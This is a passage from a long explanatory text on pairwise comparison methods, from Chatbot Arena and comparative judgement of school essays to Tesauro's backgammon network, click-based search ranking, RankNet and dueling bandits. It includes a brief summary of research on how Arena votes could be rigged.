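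The site also stopped showing visitors 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. This can distort the scores because the mixture of prompts changed over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a score from the older mixture, so one that is good at Russian may never get credit for it. If the prompts had stayed the same, the removals would have mattered little, because the Bradley–Terry model can compare two models through opponents they have in common. In a simulation with four models and a changing mixture of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulated models had very uneven abilities, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

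Outsiders could try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. They would first have to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer, for instance by training a program to recognise each model's style. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) points out that only about 1% of votes involve any particular model, so waiting for it to appear is slow. But the scores are all connected, so raising the score of an opponent that the favoured model has often beaten makes those wins count for more. In experiments on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred dishonest votes of this kind were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that an attacker would need a few thousand. In a note included in that paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no such attempts at the time.

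Preference leaderboards have limits even when votes are honest. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that they measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. Its evidence comes largely from the study by Singh and colleagues. Their training experiment shows that a model can do much better on Arena prompts without gaining general knowledge, but not whether the improved answers were more persuasive or better suited to the questions visitors ask.

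## Comparing school essays instead of marking them

A chess game can only produce a comparison, but essays can be either marked or compared. A teacher can give each essay a mark, which is an absolute rating, or keep deciding which of two essays is better until a statistical model has enough results to score them all. Comparing takes more organising, but its advocates say it is worth the trouble because people are better at comparing than at scoring.

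Kate Hevner, a student of Thurstone's methods at Chicago, made an early test of this in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*. She had 370 students judge the same 20 samples of handwriting in three ways. They chose the better sample in each of the 190 possible pairs, ranked the 20 from best to worst, and sorted a larger set of 72, which included the 20, into eleven piles ordered by quality. Sorting into piles is a form of absolute rating, since it in effect gives each sample a grade from 1 to 11.

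Hevner treated each ranking as a set of pairwise choices, so she could apply Thurstone's Case V to the rankings as well as the pairs. When she plotted the two sets of scores against each other, they fell on a straight line. The scores from the piles fell on a curve, so the piles spaced the samples differently. She attributed this partly to an "end effect". A judge who thinks one sample is much better than the rest of the top pile can't place it any higher, so errors in placing the best and worst samples can only move them towards the middle.

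This is weak evidence that people compare better than they rate. Hevner had no independent measure of the handwriting's quality. She also used the same formula to score the two methods that agreed, but scored the piles by their medians, so the difference could have come from the statistics as easily as from the judging. She accepted that a final verdict needed better statistics for the piles.

Laboratory work on simpler judgments gave the idea firmer support. In a 1956 review, the psychologist George Miller described listeners who heard tones one at a time and had to identify each one. They rarely made mistakes with four different tones but often did with five or more, although people can tell far more tones apart when they hear two in succession. In 2005 Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed that people have no lasting internal scale for such tasks and identify each tone by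 comparing it with the one before. Miller also found that people do better when items differ in several ways at once, as essays do, so the limit for tones does not mean that a teacher can use only five or six grades.

### Pollitt's case and adaptive pairing

Alastair Pollitt, who directed research at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment in the late 1990s, argued in 2004 that examiners should stop marking. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) sets out his reasoning. An examiner who marks an essay against a written description of a grade is really comparing it with essays she remembers, and other examiners remember different ones. Pollitt wrote that "the judge's standard cancels out" if she compares two actual essays instead.

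Suppose a strict examiner takes *c* marks off everything she reads. Essay A, worth *a*, looks to her like *a* − *c*, and essay B looks like *b* − *c*. The difference between them is:

(*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b*

A lenient examiner has a different *c* but sees the same difference between two essays. The subtraction removes differences in severity but not in taste. If one examiner cares most about spelling and another about ideas, they may still pick different essays.

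Comparative judgment assesses work by combining many such comparisons into a scale with a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry. Kimbell's group at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried it in 2006 with six judges and 20 paper portfolios of pupils' work. The result correlated at 0.89 with an earlier ranking, but the judges sat round a table and kept having to wait for portfolios that someone else was reading. The group moved the work online. In its main trial, 28 judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

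Pollitt's system saved effort through adaptive pairing, which uses earlier results to choose each new pair. The first round was random. In the next three, the software used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, pairing portfolios that had won equally often. From then on, it estimated latent scores after every round and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 units apart, where the better portfolio should win roughly two times in three.

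The software avoided distant pairs because a predictable result teaches little. If *p* is the probability that the first portfolio wins, the information from one comparison is:

*I* = *p*(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two portfolios are evenly matched. At odds of two to one it is 0.22, still about 90% of the maximum. If the better portfolio wins 95% of the time, it falls to just under 0.05, about a fifth of the maximum.

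After 17 rounds, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units, and the typical error in a score was about 0.67. Pollitt turned these into a coefficient of reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores is real:

reliability = 1 − (error / spread)²

The spread of the scores was 4.45 times the measurement error, which gives a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. Exam boards rarely get reliability this high from marking essays.

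### How close pairs inflate the reliability

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment thought these figures were too high. He simulated adaptive pairing, which let him set the true quality of every item. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, reported that the coefficient could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random.

For example, suppose 16 essays are exactly equal in quality and the judges toss a coin. After four Swiss rounds, one essay will have won every time, four will have won three times, six twice, four once, and one never. Adaptive pairing then mostly matches the lucky essays with each other. They still win half the time, but against opponents with high scores, as a good essay would. Random pairing would often match them with unlucky essays, and winning only half of those comparisons would bring their scores back toward the middle. Under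 adaptive pairing, judges rarely compare the top essays with the bottom ones, so the scores stay spread out and the formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

A second panel provides a better check. Kimbell describes a test in which two panels judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The coefficient was 0.95, so the two rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics, the rankings agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and coefficients of around 0.9.

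Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive with random pairing on 150 real English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. The reliability coefficient was 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.72 for random pairing (0.70 in their first analysis). They also had judges compare some of the essays in every possible pair, which showed how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for the stretch lowered the adaptive coefficient from 0.97 to 0.82 in the first analysis.

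More reliable scores should predict pupils' other results better. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether the adaptive scores did this for the pupils' English coursework. The correlation with coursework was 0.57 for the random scores. A rise in reliability from 0.72 to 0.97 should have increased it to about 0.66, but the correlation for the adaptive scores was 0.51.

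Kimbell, who led the project that developed adaptive comparative judgment, accepts that the problem was real. In his account, the software's developers ran their own simulations and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges struggled to tell the items apart. With expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing. The developers recommended pairs 1.5 to 2.5 units apart and a minimum of 12 to 15 rounds. Bramley agreed that this should remove the inflation, but asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worth it.

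The information formula suggests that he had a point. At a gap of 1.5 units, a comparison gives 60% of the maximum information, compared with 90% under the original rule. Random pairs give about 50% on average on a scale with the spread that Bramley considers realistic, so most of the gain over random pairing is lost. Kimbell prefers to think of adaptivity as adjustable. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, from the company that now sells the system, calls Bramley's critique "vital" and says that users can trust the repaired version. Others remain wary. Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) say in *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* that earlier tests of their own adaptive method excluded Pollitt's because of Bramley's findings.

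### Rebuilding the comparisons from marks

None of this shows whether comparing works better than marking, because random pairing works too. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) describes two explanations for the success of comparative judgment. Advocates say that people judge better when they see two pieces of work side by side. Benton and Gallacher suspected that the method just collects many judgments quickly and combines them well. An ordinary exam essay gets one mark from one examiner, and nobody adjusts it for that examiner's severity. Comparative judgment uses a statistical model to combine a dozen or more judgments of each essay.

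Benton and Gallacher found a way to separate the two explanations. In an earlier study, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 GCSE essays out of 40. The researchers took the pairs from the random-pairing study and replaced each judge's choice with one based on an examiner's marks. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, the winner was now whichever essay the first examiner had marked higher. They settled ties at random. Then they fitted scores to the new choices, keeping the pairs, the number of judgments and the statistical method the same but using marks in place of direct comparisons.

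They judged each method by how well its scores correlated with the pupils' English coursework and with their results in English literature. They avoided reliability coefficients, partly because of the inflation Bramley had found. In the table, "adjusted" means they subtracted each examiner's average mark and divided by the spread of her marks.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
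|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

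The rebuilt comparisons predicted about as well as the real ones. They were slightly worse for coursework and slightly better for literature, so putting two essays side by side had no detectable benefit. Adjusting for severity also produced much of the benefit that Pollitt had attributed to comparing. With that adjustment, a single mark predicted as well as 14 adaptive comparisons.

Comparing two essays was quick, taking about three and a half minutes. But each essay needed so many comparisons that the process took longer than marking it three times. The resulting scores predicted only about as well as two marks, and slightly less well than two adjusted marks.

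The average of all 17 marks predicted much better than the rebuilt comparisons, even though both came from the same set of marks. The average used a few more marks per essay, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Turning marks of 30 and 18 into a win for the first essay also discards the 12-mark difference between them.

Benton and Gallacher found little evidence that judges reward different qualities when they compare essays than when they mark them. The random-pair scores correlated at 0.80 with the average mark, and even a perfect measure of the same skill could have reached only about 0.85. Judges who compared essays favoured long ones no more than the principal examiner did.

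This is one study of one essay question, and its correlations are based on fewer than 130 pupils, so it could have missed a modest benefit from comparing. The people who compared had marked this exam before and worked on screen, while the 17 examiners were new to the question and worked on paper. The marking time is also rough, because it comes from a questionnaire in which examiners estimated how long they took over two questions together. If marking one essay took 12 minutes, marking it twice would have taken as long as the comparisons.

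Other work is more favourable to comparison. Wheadon (2018), in *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!*, summarises a history essay study by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. By his reading, comparison was as reliable as single marking after four judgments per essay, and as reliable as double marking after five. At the speed of the GCSE judges, five judgments would take about nine minutes. Both sides have an interest in the result, since Wheadon works for No More Marking, which sells comparative judgment to schools, and Cambridge Assessment runs exam boards.

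### When comparing beats scoring

Examiners have practice and a mark scheme, which many people who judge things for computer scientists lack. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) studied people without these advantages in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They began with an argument for always preferring ratings, which holds only if comparisons derived from ratings are as accurate as those people make directly. The argument is that a rating from 0 to 100 carries more information than a choice between two items, and that ratings can be converted into comparisons.

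Shah and colleagues checked this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they assigned 100 workers at random either to give numbers or to compare. They then turned the numbers into comparisons, much as Benton and Gallacher later did with marks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a fuller version of the paper, gives revised figures:

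| Task | Errors in real comparisons | Errors in comparisons made from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Real comparisons did better on every task except the taglines. They were also faster on every task, though partly because workers gave one answer per pair instead of two.

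So these workers gained something from comparing, unlike the examiners. One likely reason is that a person can see two circles at a glance but has to read two essays one after the other. In the experiments, the gain almost disappeared for spelling mistakes, the task most like marking. The examiners' mark scheme may also have made their ratings more consistent. Christiano and colleagues ran their own test when they chose comparisons for training machines in 2017.

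Shah and colleagues then asked how much more accurate comparisons have to be. Suppose there are *d* items and *n* judgments, spread evenly. Ratings have random errors with standard deviation *σ*ᵣ, and comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V with noise *σ*. With the best possible estimates in the worst case, the average squared error per item is:

ratings: *σ*ᵣ² × *d*/*n*

comparisons: between *b*₁ × *σ*² × *d*/*n* and *b*₂ × *σ*² × *d*/*n*

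The factors *b*₁ and *b*₂ depend on the noise and on how widely the items' true scores can vary, but not on *d* or *n*. Collecting more judgments therefore helps both methods equally and doesn't change which is better. Comparisons are sure to be better if *b*₂*σ*² is less than *σ*ᵣ², and ratings are sure to be better if *b*₁*σ*² is greater than *σ*ᵣ². Between those limits, the theory doesn't determine which is better. With the constants in the 2014 version, *b*₂ is at least 400,000 times *b*₁, so this range is enormous. The practical advice to try both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing is more useful.

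The researchers also estimated scores from five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons ordered the items better than ratings did on all three. The scores from comparisons had half the squared error of those from ratings when workers judged distances, but ratings were very slightly more accurate for spelling mistakes.

The same mathematics complicates the case for adaptive pairing. Comparing every item with every other, or every item with one central item, keeps the worst-case error close to its minimum. The error is much larger in a chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours. Doubling the number of items without adding comparisons increases the total squared error about fourfold in the first two designs and at least eightfold in a chain. Each comparison between closely matched items gives more information, but a design made up mostly of such pairs starts to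 resemble a chain, and small errors add up between the top and bottom of the ranking.

### AI judges

The largest body of evidence on AI judges of school writing comes from No More Marking, which sells the service. The company first had a language model mark each piece of writing, but switched to comparisons after finding that the model made "baffling errors". The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 UK schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. The company recommends that schools leave 90% of the judging to AI.

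No More Marking's *The black box of AI assessment* reports that two people agree on which of two essays is better about 85% of the time. Such rates depend heavily on the pairs, since almost any judge can tell an excellent essay from a poor one, so the size of the disagreements matters too. On a scale from about 300 to 700, the AI and a teacher disagreed about essays more than 80 points apart in 324 cases, or 0.24% of the teachers' decisions. The company says that all the really big disagreements so far were human errors, such as a teacher rejecting a good essay in poor handwriting, but it made that judgment itself. Agreement also cannot reveal a bias that teachers and AI share, such as a preference for long essays.

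No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports lower agreement for history essays, at 77%. It also reports that AI marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, whereas human comparisons routinely reach 0.7 or more. This doesn't show that AI is better at comparing than at marking, because comparative judgment also uses many judgments per essay and a statistical model. Rebuilding comparisons from several AI marks, as Benton and Gallacher did with examiners' marks, would help separate these effects.

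AI marks vary widely in quality. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found no significant agreement between human markers and any of the models it tested on university essays. Yet it cites a review in which most studies found good or excellent agreement.

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) had one fairly small language model both score and compare pieces of creative writing, repeating each judgment five times. They estimated that ranking by scores was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing directly. But the comparisons picked the piece that experts preferred only 55% to 64% of the time, and the model's scores had almost no relation to the experts' scores. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how poor the model's scores were.

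Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in law, reported in *JudgmentBench* (2026) and described in the review *SoK* (2026). Practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their scores on a rubric (a list of criteria) barely recovered it. An AI grader built on GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' orderings more closely when it compared answers than when it used a rubric. *SoK* attributes the difference to how graders used the rubric rather than to comparison itself, because in another study an AI that compared answers using a rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading. It also notes that AI judges can favour an answer because of its length or its position on the page.

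A good rubric can reverse the result. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) tested ways of judging feedback on pupils' essays, all using GPT-5.5. A detailed rubric matched the experts' preference for 125 of 136 pairs, and direct comparison matched it for 107. The researchers had developed the rubric themselves, using other essays from the same project.

Some recent designs use both comparisons and individual ratings. Comparisons alone cannot show whether an essay deserves a pass, so *Pair2Score* (2026) trains an AI marker on comparisons first and then on actual marks. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for choosing the best few items from a large pool on a small budget. The method tends to start with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which cheaply separate the good items from the bad. It then moves towards comparisons among items close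 to the cut-off, where two items could both get a thumbs-up without showing which is better. It beat the existing methods in simulations without human judges.

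## Backgammon and web search: programs trained on which option is better

A backgammon program must score new positions in almost every game, whereas a panel that compares essays can score only the essays it has seen. The program therefore needs a function that scores a position from the arrangement of the pieces. In 1988 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained such a function on an expert's choices, and search engineers later did much the same for web pages. Both used the third ingredient, generalising scores to unseen items, long before anyone applied it to a chatbot.

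### Learning from the move an expert picks

A backgammon player usually has about 20 legal moves after rolling the dice. Tesauro's earlier program had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. His *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* gives two reasons for dropping the scores. First, an expert would need far too long to score every move in thousands of positions. Even the obviously bad moves would need scores, because a network that never sees bad moves tends to score everything highly. Second, and more important in his view, experts don't think in scores. They look at the options and pick one. Recording that pick alongside the 19 or so rejected moves gives about 19 comparisons for no extra effort, but no information about the order of the rejected moves.

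The network takes in two board positions, each the result of a possible move. It should output 1 if the expert prefers the first and 0 if the expert prefers the second. An ordinary network trained this way could be inconsistent, ranking position *a* above *b* when *a* comes first but *b* above *a* when they are swapped. Its rankings could also be circular, which would leave the program with no best move.

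Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two identical halves. Each half sees one position and reduces it to a single number, *v*. The output depends only on the difference:

output = *f*(*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*))

Swapping the positions changes the sign of the difference, which reverses the preference. The preferences cannot form a cycle, because numerical scores always have a consistent order. Standard networks of the time used the logistic curve for *f*, which makes the output the Bradley–Terry probability, with *v* as the latent score. Tesauro cites neither Bradley and Terry nor Thurstone, and describes the design as a way of making the answers consistent.

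For training data, he played both sides of 400 games and recorded his moves. He sorted the positions into five categories, trained a separate network for each, and set aside 200 positions per category for testing. He also had the full program play against him and Gammontool, which he considered the best commercial program.

| Test | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same move as the expert: largest category | 58% | 65% |
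| Bringing pieces home | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bringing pieces home | 60% | 66% |
| Taking pieces off the board | 82% | 83% |
| Opponent taking pieces off | 56% | 54% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | 35% | 42% |

The gain in the largest category is 14 of the 200 test positions, so some of it could be luck. The Gammontool result is a little firmer because it comes from 500 games with the old program and 2,000 with the new one. The old program also made an atrocious blunder in about every other game, often for no reason Tesauro could find, while the new one blundered less and its mistakes were understandable.

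Tesauro changed more than the training method, though. The old network had about 8,000 weights (adjustable numbers) and needed a description of each move in terms that experts use. The new one had about 300 weights and used only the position after each move. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from comparisons, but it does show that a very small network can learn a useful score from them. Adding more layers didn't help, so each position's score was a weighted sum of facts about the board.

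Paul Utgoff and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts were working on a similar idea, which they called learning from state preferences. Suppose *F* is a list of a position's features and *w* is a list of weights. If an expert chooses position *C* over position *B*, the weights should satisfy:

*w* · (*F*(*C*) − *F*(*B*)) > 0

Only the difference between the two lists matters, so learning from a pair is no more complicated than learning from a single position. One of Utgoff's programs learned partly from its own experience of solving a puzzle, and consulted the expert only when its last prediction had been badly wrong. On the hardest version of the puzzle it needed 24 answers, compared with 31 for a program that relied on the expert throughout. The expert was a search procedure that always found the best move, so the test gives little evidence about learning from fallible people.

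### Reading a click as a comparison

Few search engine users will stop to say which results were good, but the engine can log their clicks at almost no cost. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University argued against the simplest interpretation of a click, which is as an absolute rating that the page is relevant. He cited an earlier team's test of three ranking methods on one search engine. People judged the methods to be very different in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three, apparently because users clicked the best of whatever they saw.

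Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and seventh results. If she read down the page, she passed over the second result before clicking the third, so she probably thought the third looked better. By the same reasoning, she preferred the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Her clicks yield five comparisons, none of which come from the click on the first result, because no result was above it.

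His program scores a page by a weighted sum of features, such as how well its title matches the query and whether Google puts it in the top ten. Like Utgoff, he subtracted one page's features from the other's and looked for weights that make the preferred page's score higher. Finding the weights that violate the fewest comparisons is computationally intractable, so his method, called Ranking SVM, minimises a penalty for each pair instead:

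penalty = max(0, 1 − (preferred page's score − other page's score))

The penalty is zero once the preferred page leads by at least one unit. A lead of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.6, and a deficit of 0.4 gives a penalty of 1.4. Another term penalizes large weights.

When a program learns only from skipped results, every comparison favours a lower result over a higher one, so it could satisfy them all by reversing the list. To prevent this, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each page a user had clicked, each ranking that page above one picked at random from the candidates. He says that these kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, though it restrains the policy rather than the scores.

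To test the method, Joachims built a search engine that pooled results from Google and four rivals. About 20 artificial intelligence researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it, and within three weeks they had entered 260 queries that led to at least one click. He then showed them lists that mixed results from the learned ranking and another ranking. When the other ranking was Google's, users clicked more of the learned ranking's top results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, with no difference on another 46. Some of that advantage could have come from pooling five engines, but the learned ranking also beat a simple pool of the same engines, by 21 queries to 9, so the training probably helped too. The users had similar interests, and the program learned to favour a well-known archive of scientific papers. Training might have improved the results less for a more varied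 group.

### Where people look and where they click

The method assumes that people read down the page and that their clicks reflect what they read. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this by tracking people's eyes in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They asked 34 Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Other people judged how promising each result looked from its title and short extract. In a second experiment, with 22 students, the researchers swapped the top two results for some and reversed the order of the whole page for others, and none of the students suspected anything.

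The students did tend to read downwards, but they skipped some results. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. The eye tracker failed to register some glances, so the true figures are probably higher. Even so, Joachims's rule counts some results as rejected that the student never read.

The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The swapped pages help to rule out the possibility that this happened only because Google put the better page first. On those pages, when a student clicked only one of the top two results, the first got 15 out of 16 clicks if the judges preferred it and 10 out of 17 if they preferred the second. The students were responding to the content, but they also showed position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. The numbers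 are small, though the same pattern appeared in Google's normal order.

The researchers then compared several rules for turning clicks into preferences. The table shows how often each rule agreed with the judges:

| Rule | Google's order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats those skipped above it | 81% | 83% |
| A clicked result beats the next one down, if not clicked | 84% | 70% |
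| A later click beats an earlier one | 67% | 29% |

The judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time in the first experiment and 83% in the second, so the top rule did nearly as well as asking another person. That rule stays accurate when the order of results changes because a user who clicks a lower result has acted against her bias toward higher ones. The rule about the next result down looks better than it is because it mostly repeats Google's own ordering, and someone who clicked the first link every time would score 62%.

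These judges saw only what the students saw before clicking. When judges assessed the pages themselves in a separate set of judgments, agreement with the top rule in the second experiment fell from 83% to 78%. The difference could be chance, but users do click before they have read the page. A program trained on clicks therefore learns partly what makes people click, which became a larger concern when recommender systems began optimising for engagement. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) later found that click preferences also hold between results from different searches when a user keeps rewording the same query.

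### RankNet and the Bradley–Terry likelihood

Microsoft had people grade web pages from 1 (a poor match for the query) to 5 (an excellent one). Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, turned those absolute ratings into pairs of pages and trained a neural network called RankNet on them. They argued that a search engine only has to put pages in the right order, so training it to reproduce the grades would make the problem unnecessarily hard.

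RankNet takes 569 measurements of how a page relates to a query and produces one number. If the outputs for two pages are *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the first should rank higher is *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). The loss, or training penalty, compares this with a target probability *T*:

loss = −*T* log *P* − (1 − *T*) log(1 − *P*)

When the first page has the higher grade, *T* is 1 and the second term disappears:

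loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))]

This is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for a single comparison. Summed over all pairs, it gives −ℓ, the quantity Stiennon and colleagues minimised to train their reward model. The slope for each pair pushes the first page's score up in proportion to *T* − *P*, just as Elo's update moves a rating in proportion to *S* − *E*.

RankNet computes every page's score with the same network, so correcting the scores of one pair can also change those of thousands of other pages, including new ones, whereas a chess game changes only the two players' ratings.

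Burges and colleagues mention Bradley and Terry, but call their model too restrictive because it can't represent certainty. If A always beats B and B always beats C, no set of positive strengths fits. But RankNet's formula can't represent certainty either, because it reaches a probability of 1 only when the gap between the outputs is infinite. For any finite outputs, the two models are identical. The paper also derives a rule for chaining probabilities that is equivalent to Good's rule of multiplying odds.

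The loss can also handle ties. Setting *T* to 0.5 makes the penalty smallest when the two scores are equal. In tests on artificial data, training on ties made almost no difference.

The main test used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, two-thirds of them for training. The graded pages, plus some ungraded ones treated as poor matches, produced almost 3.5 million pairs. The researchers measured success with a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. A simple network trained on individual pages scored 0.460. The same kind of network scored 0.477 when trained with RankNet's loss, and 0.488 with a hidden layer added. The margins of error were about 0.01, so both gains were modest. The rankings were probably better than these scores indicate, because graders had seen only about 1% of the pages in the test and an ungraded page counted as irrelevant even if it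 was good.

Microsoft used RankNet in its search engine. Burges's Microsoft retrospective *RankNet*, written about ten years later, says the previous system took several days to train on a cluster of computers, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one computer. It also says that RankNet's loss counts a pair of pages far down the list as much as the few results people actually read. The team's next method, LambdaRank, multiplied each pair's training update by how much the quality measure would change if the two pages swapped places, so pairs near the top counted more. The standard reward-model loss has no such weighting, so it treats a mistake between two poor summaries the same as a mistake between two excellent ones.

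The RankNet paper cites neither Tesauro nor Joachims, although all three programs learn from pairs and give each item a single score. This fits the Stanford course's account of different fields independently reinventing the same ideas.

### Choosing which rankings to compare

A company with a new ranking method needs to know whether users prefer it to the old one. An A/B test shows each version to a different group of users and compares the groups' average behaviour. Interleaving instead mixes both rankings into a single list and records which ranking's results each user clicks. Joachims used this method in his Dortmund experiment. Wherever a user stops reading the mixed list, she has seen almost the same number of top results from each ranking, so position bias affects both about equally.

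He gives the example of a search for "support vector machine", a kind of learning program. The user clicks the first, third and seventh links in the mixed list. By then she has seen the top four results from both ranking A and ranking B. All three pages she clicked are in A's top four, and only one of them is also in B's, so A wins the comparison.

Interleaving also cancels out some of the differences between people. In an A/B test, a user who clicks on everything raises the average for whichever version she gets, but when the rankings are interleaved she clicks on results from both. Pollitt made the same argument about strict and lenient examiners. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, described the technique as increasingly popular. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in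 which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* covers as many as 75 experiments in online shopping. Interleaving only compares rankings, though, so the one that gets more clicks may still be bad.

With dozens of possible rankings, someone has to decide which to compare next. Labellers are paid to look at bad summaries, but people using a search engine are trying to find something, and each bad ranking makes that harder. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), by Yue, Broder and colleagues, accounts for this harm mathematically. The name comes from a classic problem about a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the duelling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns which did better, but never sees a payout.

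They write the probability that one ranking beats another as ½ + *ε*, where *ε* measures its advantage. The cost of showing a user two rankings, called regret, is the sum of the best ranking's advantages over them:

regret = *ε*(best, first) + *ε*(best, second)

Suppose two rankings are shown, and the best ranking would beat the first 60% of the time and the second 55% of the time. The regret for showing them is the sum of those margins above 50%, or 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Pairing the best ranking with itself adds no regret, but the comparison gives no information, so a good method has to find the best ranking quickly and then stop experimenting.

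The algorithm picks one ranking as the champion and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops a challenger once the champion is clearly ahead, and replaces the champion once a challenger is clearly ahead. An improved version also drops every challenger that is trailing the old champion when the replacement happens, even if the evidence is weak. This keeps the total expected regret within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. Close contests take longest, since halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

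One assumption behind this guarantee is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A's advantage over C is at least as large as A's over B and B's over C. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this, but real users' preferences may not. *Beat the Mean Bandit* gives results for six ranking methods on a website for scientific papers. The third beat the fourth 54% of the time and the fourth beat the fifth 54% of the time, but the third beat the fifth only 51% of the time. The results contained no circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and differences this small may partly reflect noise.

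Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, used comparisons to create new rankings. Their program starts with a list of weights that determine the ranking, nudges them in a random direction and interleaves the old and new rankings. If the user prefers the new one, the program moves its weights a little in that direction. Otherwise it keeps the old weights and tries another direction. In simulations, it did about as well as a similar method that received the exact probability that the new ranking would win, instead of one noisy comparison.

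This method learns by trial and error from human preferences, which makes it the closest thing in web search to RLHF. But it has no reward model, so every step needs a new judgment from a live user, and only the current weights carry over from one comparison to the next. A search engine with millions of queries a day can collect that many judgments, but paying a labeller to judge every attempt by a robot or a language model would be far too expensive.

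### A score that nothing learns to exploit

RankNet already had the central part of a modern reward model, a neural network that turns an item's content into one number. Both train on pairs with the same loss, learn only from comparisons between items for the same query or prompt, and can score items nobody has compared. The biggest difference in their inputs is that RankNet used 569 measurements chosen by engineers, while a reward model built on a language model uses the text itself.

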